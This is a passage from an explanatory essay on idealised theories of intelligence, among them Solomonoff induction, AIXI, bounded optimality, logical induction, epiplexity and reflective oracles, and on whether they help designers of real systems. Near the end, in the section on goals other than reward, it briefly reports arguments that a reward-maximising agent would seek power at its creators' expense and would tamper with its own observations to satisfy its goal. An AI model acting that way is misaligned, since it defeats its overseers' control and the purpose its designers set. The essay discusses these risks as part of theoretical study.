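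Solomonoff induction could similarly guide work on existing systems by leading designers to look for broader data or better ways to compress it. But it is harder to use than Carnot's limit, which an engineer can calculate from two temperatures to see how far an engine falls short. Nobody can calculate AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and the score depends on the choice of universal machine. A developer therefore cannot tell how close a language model is to the limit.

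## Does assuming unlimited computation leave out the hard part of intelligence?

The comparison with heat engines assumes that Solomonoff induction and a real reasoner do the same kind of thing, except that the ideal does it without losses. Some critics reject this assumption because they think intelligence consists largely of finding good answers with limited time and memory. For them, a theory that allows unlimited computation leaves out the problem that needs explaining.

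### A rule that nobody can follow

The critic who raised the objection about formulas for π made a broader argument in 2018. It concerns the way theorists construct ideals of this kind:

1. Take the set S of practical strategies, meaning every way of predicting or acting that a real agent could carry out.
2. An agent's observations give some evidence about which strategies in S work well.
3. Define the ideal, R, as the rule "find the best strategy in S, given the evidence, and follow it". (Usually R averages over the strategies and gives more weight to the successful ones.)
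4. R does about as well as the best strategy in S, because it can draw on that strategy along with all the others.
5. R is not in S, because no real agent could search through every practical strategy.

For Solomonoff induction, S contains the computable predictors, and R is uncomputable. The bound on log loss is an exact version of step 4.

Any system that someone builds is a single member of S. Even if it is a good idea to average over many models and penalise complicated ones, a designer can do so only in a computable form, and the resulting program is just one of the strategies that R searches. MC-AIXI-CTW, for example, averages over a huge number of context trees, but it is still one ordinary program. R adds only the benefit of averaging over every such program, which no designer can have. The critic concludes that we can learn from the theory of R only what no real system can do.

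The critic also objects to saying that good systems approximate R. A rule for playing chess could consult all possible chess players and give more weight to the moves of those with better records. A grandmaster would often choose the same move as this rule, but without consulting anyone. Calling the grandmaster an approximation of the rule doesn't explain how the grandmaster finds good moves.

A sceptical character in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes a similar point. Solomonoff induction includes every good way of reasoning among its programs, and natural selection did something similar, in a sense, when it produced human brains, but a theory of how genes spread does not explain how brains think. The character defending Solomonoff induction concedes that it may lead to good reasoning without itself containing all the principles of good reasoning.

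### What survives of the ideal

One defender replied that the critic had confused what a system does with how it does it. People say a neural network approximates a function when its outputs are close to the function's, however it computes them. By that standard, the grandmaster does approximate the rule. But the critic wanted to know why one program comes closer to the ideal than another, and knowing how close each one comes doesn't explain that.

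The same defender had a better example from computer vision. To work out how a depth camera is moving, a program compares the clouds of points that the camera measures from one moment to the next. This is very hard if anything in the scene might have changed in any way. But if most of the difference comes from simple changes such as shifts and rotations, the program can use a method that takes little computation. It pairs each point with the nearest one in the next cloud, calculates the movement that best lines up the pairs, and repeats. When the system fails, an engineer can recheck the assumptions that made this method possible, and may find that something in the scene was moving by itself.

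Starting from the general problem helps an engineer who simplifies it step by step, because the engineer knows what each simplification gave up. Language models were not developed by simplifying Solomonoff induction, so their developers have no similar list of losses to check.

Another defender pointed to the success of depth-limited minimax. But minimax defines the value of a position by the values of the positions that can follow, and a program can apply this relationship as many moves ahead as it has time for. R is more like testing every chess program by brute force, which doesn't use that relationship.

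Limited searches over strategies can still be useful, as the training of neural networks shows. The bound on log loss also holds for an average over any list of predictors, so at least one lesson from the theory applies to real systems, and the critic's conclusion is too strong in this respect. But designers still have to choose which predictors to include and find a fast way to search or average over them. R cannot help with either task, because it includes every predictor and does not account for speed.

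### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Probabilities usually change when new evidence arrives, but the British statistician I. J. Good pointed out that they can also change through thinking alone. A perfect reasoner would never need probabilities of this second kind, which Good called dynamic in the 1970s. Chess was one of his main examples.

Suppose a chess player thinks there is a 60% chance that White can force a win from a given position. After ten minutes of analysis, the player finds a good defence for Black and lowers the estimate to 5%. The position and the rules have not changed, so the player has learned something without observing anything new.

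Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about what follows from known rules. If the rules of chess imply that White can force a win, it is a contradiction to say that the rules hold and White cannot force a win. The theory gives contradictions a probability of zero, so anyone who follows it and knows the rules must be certain from the start that White can force a win. A perfect reasoner already knows the value of every position, so it has nothing to learn by thinking.

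Everyone else faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, because working it out takes computation. Suppose a player gives move A a 60% chance of winning and move B a 55% chance, and treats the two as independent. Playing A at once wins with a probability of 60%. If the player has time to analyse B completely, they can play B if it wins and A if it does not. The probability of winning is then

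0.55 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.82

so the analysis is worth 22 percentage points. To a perfect reasoner it would be worth nothing. Chess programs face this kind of choice all the time, because they must decide which line to search next and when to stop. In the 1960s Good had already suggested searching further in positions where more analysis was likely to change the estimate. Shannon's evaluation function also exists only because of logical uncertainty, since it estimates something that the rules already determine.

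Solomonoff's predictor involves uncertainty about which program produced the data, but no uncertainty about what a given program will print, which is a form of logical uncertainty. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has asked whether there is any real problem in which logical uncertainty doesn't matter much, given that without it people would have solved all of mathematics. One answer was that people can sometimes isolate a small problem and consider every relevant hypothesis. Legg's example with three kinds of coin is such a problem.

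### How much did AlphaZero learn?

If a reasoner can learn something by thinking, it should be possible to measure how much. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, AlphaZero gained almost no information from self-play, which is a strange result. Its network has tens of millions of parameters, but anyone could recreate them by rerunning the training with the same random seed. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and the training program is also short, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is very low.

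Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this answer is wrong because it ignores the thousands of hours of computation between the rules and the finished network. They propose a measure for observers with limited computing time. It considers every program P that can, within a time limit T, calculate the probability of any possible set of data and also generate samples. The best program is the one that minimises

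|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected log loss on the data X. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Its expected log loss is the data's time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures how much structure the observer can learn from the data, and the entropy measures what still looks random to that observer.

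An invented example shows how the time limit matters. Suppose there are a million bits of data and three candidate programs:

| Program | Length in bits | Log loss in bits | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 50% | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1 second |
| Uses many learned patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 | 1 hour |
| Simulates the source exactly | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 1 million years |

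An observer with one minute can use only the first program, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. With a day, the second program is best, and the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. With unlimited time, the epiplexity falls to 5,000 bits. The observer with a day has to learn ten times as much as the observer with unlimited time.

In chess, too, a short minimax program can play perfectly with unlimited time. With a few seconds per move, a strong player needs to know a lot about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Finzi and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's self-play created this information through computation. They did not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity, and base their argument on measurements of simpler systems.

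The output of a secure pseudorandom generator is the opposite case. Finzi and colleagues proved that this output has almost the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for an observer limited to polynomial time. Computation can therefore also create apparent randomness from which the observer can learn almost nothing.

The definition of epiplexity has the same form as the critic's rule R. Finding the best program that runs within the time limit generally takes far longer than the limit allows. This matters less for a measure than for a design, but it means researchers can only estimate epiplexity.

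### Three short rules with different results

Finzi and colleagues made their estimates by training neural networks. The simplest method adds up how far the network's loss is above its final value over the course of training. The total is close to zero if the data contain no patterns the network can learn, because the loss never falls, and it is still small if the patterns are easy, because the loss falls almost at once. A large total means the network kept learning for a long time. A second, more rigorous method uses a network that learns from samples produced by another network. This method is 2 to 10 times slower and usually gives estimates several times lower, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

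They tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. There are eight combinations of three cells, so eight bits are enough to specify any rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. They compared three rules:

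| Rule | When a cell becomes 1 | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Its left neighbour was 0 | Low | Low |
| 30 | Either its left neighbour was 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour was 1, but not both | Low | High |
| 54 | Either the cell was 1, or at least one neighbour was 1, but not both | High | Medium |

Rule 15 flips every cell and shifts the row one place to the right. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, leaving the original row shifted 48 places. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, but kept improving on rule 54 as they received more computation. Given the starting row, a very short program can print the final row under any of the three rules, so Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes them.

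Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A network without enough computation to simulate every step can still make good predictions by learning how these patterns behave. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that directly predicted the row after 64 steps with networks that also wrote out the row after every fourth step. With little computation, the direct approach was better, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step approach suddenly became better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. The network had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

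This is some of the best evidence that unlimited computation can change the nature of a problem. A designer who studied only the solution for large compute budgets would find an eight-bit rule applied 64 times and learn nothing about the travelling patterns that a predictor with less computation needs. Finzi and colleagues add that such a sudden drop is unusual. For text or images, they expect more computation to reveal more structure at any realistic budget.

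What an observer has to discover also depends on what they already know. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that a simulator can teach a risk model about financial crises because the model sees only the simulated prices. If the model also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices can collapse. But the code is useful only to a learner with time to run it. Chess players, for example, know the rules but still have much to learn because they can't work out every possible game.

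### Chess games in two orders

In both Kolmogorov's and Shannon's theories of information, the order in which one receives two pieces of information makes practically no difference to the total. Finzi and colleagues tested whether order matters to a network. They trained transformers of 1 million to 160 million parameters on two versions of a set of chess games from Lichess, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first.

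Working out the final position from the moves is routine. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, because the network has to infer how the pieces got there. With little computation, the two versions gave similar results. With more, the version that began with the final position had higher entropy, meaning the networks predicted it less well, and higher epiplexity, meaning they learned more from it.

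The extra learning helped with one of two new tasks. After further training on 50,000 examples, networks with 10 million parameters did equally well on difficult chess puzzles whichever version they had started with. But those that had started with the final position were significantly more accurate at sorting positions into nine categories based on Stockfish's evaluation. A developer who chose the data with the lower log loss would have picked the less useful version.

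A difference on one task with one size of network is modest evidence. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success, since the structure a network learns may be irrelevant to its next task. Still, developers must decide which data to train on, and this theory of limited observers addresses that decision. Solomonoff's bound does not help with it, because the bound compares predictors on data already chosen.

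### Wang's definition of intelligence

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Under this definition, an intelligent system has a fixed amount of computing power and must handle new tasks at any time, including ones nobody prepared it for. Wang wants a definition that is simple, close to ordinary usage, sharp enough to separate intelligent systems from others, and useful for research.

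By this definition, AIXI is not intelligent, because it never lacks computing power, although Legg and Hutter's measure ranks it above every other agent. A complete table of perfect chess moves would not be intelligent either, even though it would never lose a game it could draw. The table would give the same answer every time, whereas people, as Wang points out in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, learn most of their solutions and so may solve the same problem differently as they gain experience.

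*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, agrees that Wang's definition captures key parts of intelligence but suggests that success at tasks should count for slightly more. People call an animal or a human expert intelligent partly because of what they achieve. Designers care about results however intelligence is defined, so the choice of definition cannot settle whether AIXI is useful to them. But Wang's definition does identify deciding what to do when there is too little time as a skill that every real system needs and AIXI lacks.

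### Ngo's lookup table

Ngo's essay *Against strong bayesianism* compares ideal reasoners to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that finds all its responses in a gigantic table. Ngo imagines a version whose table contains the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over the next million years. It would behave like an ideal superintelligence, but studying it would teach us little about reasoning, because it only looks things up. Ngo thinks Solomonoff induction has the same problem, since it replaces thinking with a simulation of every possible universe.

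Comparing Solomonoff's formula to Blockhead is only partly fair. Someone would have to work out every entry in Blockhead's table, and the table would not explain why any entry was right. Solomonoff's formula is short, and its proof explains why it predicts well. But neither contains a method a limited reasoner could use to find good answers.

Ngo also examines the advice to reason more like an ideal Bayesian, in a dialogue between Bob, who gives it, and Alice, who takes it literally. Alice asks whether she should spend time on evil demons, since an ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis, and whether each of her hypotheses should describe the whole universe. She also suggests that she need not test her ideas by making predictions in advance, because an ideal Bayesian can update just as well afterwards. Bob rejects all of this as impractical or bad for people, given their biases. His remaining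 advice includes thinking in probabilities, starting from base rates and updating often. Ngo thinks this advice is good but doesn't need support from proofs about an ideal reasoner.

A commenter on the essay described a case where the ideal did help. A large company's spelling and grammar checker combined a prior with evidence, but so many people had changed the code that nobody remembered this. The commenter worked out the formula and noticed that two exponents differed for no apparent reason. The company had chosen these values because they gave the best test results, but some of the test data had leaked into the training data. Fixing the tests and making the exponents equal improved the checker.

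Theory did guide engineering here, because knowing what the formula should look like exposed a fault. But the only theory required was Bayes' rule for a small set of hypotheses, which any computer can apply. The final version did not follow even that rule exactly, which would have required both exponents to be 1.

### One difficulty at a time

Defenders of ideal reasoners say that science often makes progress by ignoring some difficulties to study others. Physicists model a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and computer scientists compare how algorithms perform as their inputs grow without limit. Another commenter on Ngo's essay sarcastically suggested abandoning these methods too. Ngo replied that their success is surprising and that people should check whether they work in each new field. Some methods of multiplying matrices, for example, are faster than simpler ones only for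 matrices larger than any computer will ever handle.

A defender of MIRI's research gave a more specific reason for ignoring computation. Nobody knows how to make a machine infer its operator's values from the operator's behavior, even with a device that can find the best program to explain any data. Requiring the device to be fast would add a second problem without helping with the first. The defender accepted one condition, that a series of limited procedures must be able to approach the unlimited one.

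*A General Theory of Intelligence* accepts that scientists can often study problems separately and combine the solutions later. Wang argues that this fails when the supposed problems are "different aspects of a single underlying problem". A limited reasoner has to decide which hypotheses to consider, how carefully to test them and when to stop. These decisions draw on the same limited time, and a reasoner with unlimited computation doesn't have to make any of them.

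Ignoring limits on computation is useful when the problem would still be hard without them. Soares's diamond problem would be, because unlimited computing power does not settle what counts as diamond. Inferring an operator's values would also still be hard. A solution to either problem would be a real advance even if it assumed unlimited computation. But unlimited computation removes almost all the difficulty of choosing a chess move, along with the reason to learn anything about openings or tactics. The same is true of much of prediction and planning.

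The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that many paradoxes in probability theory arise because people start with an infinite case, when they should solve a finite one and then see what happens as it grows. One critic of MIRI's approach wanted to treat computation the same way. The theory would begin with a reasoner that has a fixed amount of computation and would consider unlimited computation only at the end, so it would account from the start for the computation that thinking requires.

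## Can the ideal be repaired for limited agents that are part of their world?

Ideals like AIXI treat reasoning as if it took no time or memory. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) repairs this fault with a theory that starts from a computer of fixed speed and memory. AIXI is also defined as separate from the world it reasons about, whereas every real agent is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it reasons about and smaller than it. Theorists have proposed repairs for both faults, although some critics think no repair could make such ideals useful to a designer.

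### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that searches the whole game tree would eventually find the best move, but Russell and Subramanian point out that it might take 10^50 times too long. Under tournament rules it would lose on time. I. J. Good had proposed that a player should consider the time and effort of thinking in each decision. But working out which calculations are worth making also takes time, and can be harder than choosing the move.

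Russell and Subramanian asked instead which program a designer should install. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for the same machine has a higher expected score in the same range of environments. In symbols, it is

argmax(l) V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over all the programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected score in the environments E. A real machine can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one always meets this standard. The designer does the choosing in advance, which means the machine doesn't have to spend time on it.

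Their main example is a machine that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. Slower neural networks read more accurately, but the next letter may arrive at any moment, and the machine must then use the best answer it has. Suppose network A takes 2 seconds and reads 60% of codes correctly, while network B takes 5 seconds and reads 90% correctly. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 10 seconds. (These numbers are invented.)

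| Program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| A only | 48% |
| B only | 45% |
| A, then B | 57% |

Running A first delays B's answer until the seventh second, but the machine can use A's answer if the next letter arrives before then. If the exact arrival time were known, the best program would run only the most accurate network that could finish in time.

Russell and Subramanian simulated a letter sorter with 40 networks that took 1 to 40 seconds. When letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence also performed well when arrival times became more variable.

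There are about a trillion ways to pick some of the 40 networks and run them in order of accuracy. Russell and Subramanian's method finds the best sequence in roughly a million steps, because it builds good long sequences out of good short ones. Programs in general don't divide so neatly into parts. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian had not found the best one for chess, and they thought strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve for larger classes of programs.

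They expected designers to rely heavily on learning. Training a neural network for particular hardware is a search of this kind, but nobody can show that it finds the best program. The designer also has to specify the environments and how likely each one is, which the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

Under a looser standard, a program only has to do as well as any rival when it runs on a machine some fixed number of times faster. Suppose a designer knows the best program for any given deadline but not when the deadline will come. The machine can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best ones for 2, 4 and 8 seconds. If the deadline comes after 5 seconds, the 8-second program's answer is at least as good as any 5-second program's. The whole series takes 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times as fast, so it finishes in time. A factor of four is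 always enough, and a speedup of that size is practical, unlike the factor of 2^l in Hutter's theorem about AIXItl.

### A market in mathematical statements

Bounded optimality evaluates a program by its results but does not specify what a reasoner should believe before it finishes a calculation. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI, proposed a standard for such beliefs. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 10 cents for a share in "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" therefore means a probability of 10%.

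Each day a theorem prover publishes more theorems, and the market sets new prices. A trader is a program that takes all the prices so far as input and computes in polynomial time what to buy and sell. It exploits the market if there is a limit to what it could lose but no limit to what it could gain. These possible losses and gains are assessed over every combination of truth values that the published theorems still allow. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

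Traders can profit without knowing which statements are true. If a statement costs 40 cents and its negation costs 50, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and be sure of collecting $1. If the price of a statement kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining 20 cents each time without ever holding more than one share. Every price in a logical inductor must therefore eventually settle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) extends this argument to any pattern that an efficient program can detect, since a trader could keep making money from the pattern if prices never came to reflect it.

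Garrabrant and colleagues constructed a logical inductor as follows:

1. Go through the list of all efficient traders, admitting one more each day.
2. Give each trader a budget, and scale down any order that could make it lose more than that.
3. Combine all the orders into those of one large trader, with smaller weights for traders later in the list.
4. Search for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true.

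The large trader's gains over all days add up to less than $1. If any single trader could make unlimited profits, the large trader would make a fixed share of them, so no trader can.

Step 4 works only if suitable prices exist. Consider the statement "The price of this statement today is below 50 cents." If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders profit by buying it. Otherwise it is false and they profit by selling it. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would leave the market without a workable price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that goes from buying to selling must pass through a price at which it does neither.

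Putnam's method for defeating computable predictors works in much the same way as this statement, by always producing the outcome the predictor considers less likely. A logical inductor cannot predict whether such statements are true, and it prices them near 50 cents. It still meets the criterion, because no efficient trader can profit from them either.

### What logical inductors can and cannot do

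Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the market's final prices obey the rules of probability. If an efficient program generates an endless series of theorems, the market eventually prices each new one close to $1, often long before the theorem prover reaches it. If no efficient program can predict the distant digits of π, the market eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about 10%. Its final prices for sequences of bits are also at least as good as the universal prior's probabilities, up to a constant factor, and much better for some sequences.

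Each day's prices are computable, unlike Solomonoff's predictions. But step 4 is a brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". They compare logical induction to Solomonoff's theory and say logical induction is "not intended for practical use".

No program can calculate how long the market will take to price a given theorem close to $1. Suppose one could calculate, for any statement, the day by which its price must pass 90 cents if it is a theorem, the day by which it must pass 99 cents, and so on. A statement that is not a theorem would eventually miss one of these dates, because its final price is below $1. If the statement is a theorem, a search through all proofs would eventually find its proof. Running both checks side by side would therefore decide whether any given statement is a theorem, which no program can do for a theory that can describe computer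 programs.

A logical inductor also does not select which computations to run. It could assign a probability to White winning from some position, but it would not determine which line a chess program should search next. It therefore addresses logical uncertainty but not the time and computing power that reasoning takes.

Logical induction can use narrower experts than Solomonoff induction can. Each of Solomonoff's programs has to predict all the data, whereas a trader only has to detect one kind of mistake in the combined forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues hope designers will find practical ways to combine many such experts.

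### Consistency tests for forecasting models

Developers can already use bets against inconsistent beliefs to test language models. It may take years to find out whether a forecast was right, but inconsistencies show up at once. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models related questions and calculated how much an opponent could be sure of winning by betting against the answers. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the guaranteed profit is

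−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

in a market of a standard size. If a model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, the profit is about 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing the test.

They checked ten logical rules, using up to 5,000 sets of questions per model. More consistent models tended to forecast more accurately. For some rules about conditional probabilities the correlation was above 0.9, while other rules were not very informative. One reason may be that some rules are too easy to satisfy. A model that answered 50% to every question would pass the test for negation but fail a test of conditional probabilities, because if P has a probability of 50%, and Q given P also has 50%, the probability of both should be 25%.

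Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that corrects a model's answers by betting them against each other. Its forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the corrections, but not on other rules, and they became no more accurate. Removing a few kinds of inconsistency is much easier than satisfying Garrabrant and colleagues' criterion, which requires prices to withstand every efficient trader.

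These tests are useful to developers, but they are weak evidence that logical induction is useful to them. Paleka and colleagues built on earlier consistency checks and economists' work on market makers, and the principle that rational beliefs should not allow a sure loss dates from the 1920s and 1930s.

### The anvil

Accounting for the computation that reasoning takes would not make AIXI part of its world. AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and no program can calculate what AIXI will do, so none of its hypotheses can exactly describe a world that contains AIXI. AIXItl is computable but has a similar problem, because it is longer than any program it considers.

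Critics illustrate the danger with a robot that AIXI controls from a computer in the robot's head. AIXI drops an anvil on the head to see what will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the anvil problem. According to the critics, AIXI cannot foresee its own death because its hypotheses always predict more observations. They argue that adding programs that halt would not help much. A program that halts when the anvil lands fits past observations no better than one that continues, and the instruction to halt makes it longer, so AIXI gives it less weight.

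An anonymous specialist on AIXI replied that the agent does not need the concept of death, because it can predict that its camera will show black forever and its reward will stay at the minimum. That gives it the same reason to avoid the anvil. A teacher could also punish it for smaller risks first, as parents do with children. Any learner without relevant experience might drop the anvil, and people avoid anvils without knowing exactly how their brains work.

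This reply refutes the claim that AIXI must destroy itself because it cannot represent itself. It also covers many kinds of damage. If a blow made the robot raise its right arm whenever AIXI chose the left, AIXI could treat this as a change in the environment. But the reply depends on AIXI getting suitable lessons before it meets a fatal danger, and the formula does not guarantee that it will.

### Death or ignorance

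Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI includes hypotheses that stop making predictions, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Some theorists interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose that it could instead represent ignorance about what comes next.

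Whether the end of predictions means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In an example adapted from their paper, the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 2. Each time it chooses 2, there is a 50% chance that the predictions end before the reward arrives. The first reward counts for half its value, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always choosing 1 is worth 1 in total. If the end of predictions means death, with no further reward, always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3. If it means ignorance, a cautious agent might assume that it will get the lowest possible reward, 1, at every step from then on. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent chooses 2.

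Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches real danger. Treating it as the probability of death can also make an agent seek death. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that this happens when all the agent's rewards are negative, because dying ends its losses.

### Goals other than reward

Wyeth and Hutter also let AIXI pursue goals other than reward. In 2003 Hutter thought AIXI unlikely to tamper with its reward signal. In their 2025 paper, he and Wyeth write that maximising reward would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. Their new version assigns a utility to each possible history of actions and observations, and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility.

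An optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it on day t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button at some point, but waiting one more day is always better.

This gives designers more freedom, but it does not solve Soares's diamond problem. The utility function applies to what the agent observes, so a designer still has to specify which observations count as evidence of diamonds. An agent could satisfy many such functions by holding a picture of diamonds in front of its camera. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied this danger in 2011 by imagining a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. They concluded that agents seeking reward, a set goal or correct predictions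 would keep using the device, while an agent seeking new knowledge would not. Wyeth and Hutter's framework covers agents of all these kinds, so the designer must still choose the goal.

The new version is no easier to compute. For some utility functions, a program can approach the value of the best policy from below, but that does not give it a way to find the best action.

### Reflective oracles

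An agent that shares its world with other agents needs to predict them, and they may be predicting it. An AIXI agent's hypotheses are all computable, so they cannot include another AIXI agent, which is uncomputable. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues designed the reflective oracle to let such agents reason about each other.

The oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?" The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

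The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules then allow either answer. The continuous orders in logical induction similarly let the price of a self-defeating statement settle between 0 and 1.

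An agent with a reflective oracle can consider worlds whose programs also use the oracle, including worlds that contain agents like itself. But no program can compute the oracle's answers, because another program could then use Putnam's recipe to contradict them. The best version Wyeth and colleagues could construct for their agents was limit-computable.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles in Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence, their successor to AIXI. Like Self-AIXI, the new agent predicts its own actions as well as its environment, but each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe with the agent in it. If one of these hypotheses is true, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, even while other agents learn and change their behaviour.

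Predicting oneself can also change which action is best. Suppose two copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent will always defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. The embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. If it is certain that they will choose alike, cooperating is worth 3 points and defecting is worth 1. Cooperating is better whenever the chance of choosing alike is above 5/7, or about 71%.

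The universal prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents, because one description can serve for several of them. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for AI systems built from the same model. Many decision theorists reject this kind of reasoning because neither agent's choice causes the other's. It is also risky in practice, because the theory guarantees only that the agent will eventually act almost optimally according to its own beliefs. An agent that always cooperates never finds out what would have happened if it had defected, so it may go on wrongly believing that the other agent is similar.

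An agent of this kind has hypotheses that cover its own behaviour, so it could in principle also consider that a blow to the head might change its later decisions. AIXI always plans as if it will keep choosing the best action. But the new agent needs a reflective oracle, so although it is part of its world, it isn't limited as a real part of the world would be.

### What a designer gains

Bounded optimality is the most useful of these repairs to a designer, although only in simple cases. In the mail-sorting example, it produced a better program for the same hardware and a proof that no other sequence of the available networks would do better. The original ideal never provided anything like that. Logical induction and the embedded universal agents are as general as Solomonoff induction and AIXI and no more practical to run, but they are better guides to what a general agent would have to do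 because they include problems that the originals left out.

Another approach limits the agent but keeps the world unlimited. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) consider worlds like Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which the colours of each cell and its eight neighbours determine the cell's next colour. Such a grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it could be an agent. The size of the patch limits the agent's memory, and the world is always bigger than the agent.

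Lewandowski and colleagues give the agent the goal of interactivity, which means behaving in increasingly complex ways that it can still learn to predict from its past. They define this with Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute, but in experiments they use prediction error instead. An agent's score is how much lower its errors are than those of a copy that has stopped learning. An agent does well by seeking experiences that it can learn to predict but would get wrong without further learning.

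In tests, ordinary deep neural networks struggled to keep learning in this way. Simpler networks with only linear layers did better, and improved as they became larger. Today's AI systems also have trouble learning continually, so this test might help developers compare designs. But the problem is artificial, and a high score does not mean that an agent can do anything useful.

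## How can one tell whether work on an ideal is progress toward a working system?

Chess programmers knew they were making progress because their programs won more games. Nobody can run AIXI or a useful logical inductor, so theorists need other signs of progress. Some ask whether a theory is exact enough to turn into a program, or which problems would remain with unlimited computing power. Others score real agents against the ideal's standard, test the theory's predictions on existing systems, or ask outside experts to review the work.

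### Could someone write the program?

Yudkowsky's test is to try to write the theory as a program for a computer of unlimited size. Two signs suggest that a theorist has avoided the problem instead of solving it. One is that the paper was very easy to write, which may mean that its author assumed away the confusing part. The other is that the theory contains a symbol nobody knows how to calculate, like the "goodness" of a chess move. For example, a theorist could respond to the anvil problem by adding to AIXI's formula a term for the value of everything an action might do to the agent's own hardware. The formula would look complete, but nobody could write code for the new term.

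Researchers at MIRI worked this way on the tiling agents problem, which concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves or build successors. They tried to describe the simplest agent that would build a successor with the same goals, with each successor doing the same.

If an agent judged its successor by simulating it exactly, each generation would have to be smaller than the last, because an agent must be larger than anything it simulates in full. The theorists therefore added the requirement that the agent approve its successor by general reasoning, without knowing every action the successor will take. Deep Blue's designers trusted their machine in this way, although they could not predict its moves.

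The next attempt used agents that act only after proving that an action is safe. Suppose an agent's successor follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve it, the agent has to prove that whatever those axioms prove safe really is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, rules out such a proof. If a system can prove "if this system can prove S, then S is true", it can already prove S. An agent that could prove this for every S could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. An agent can approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can approve only one with still weaker axioms.

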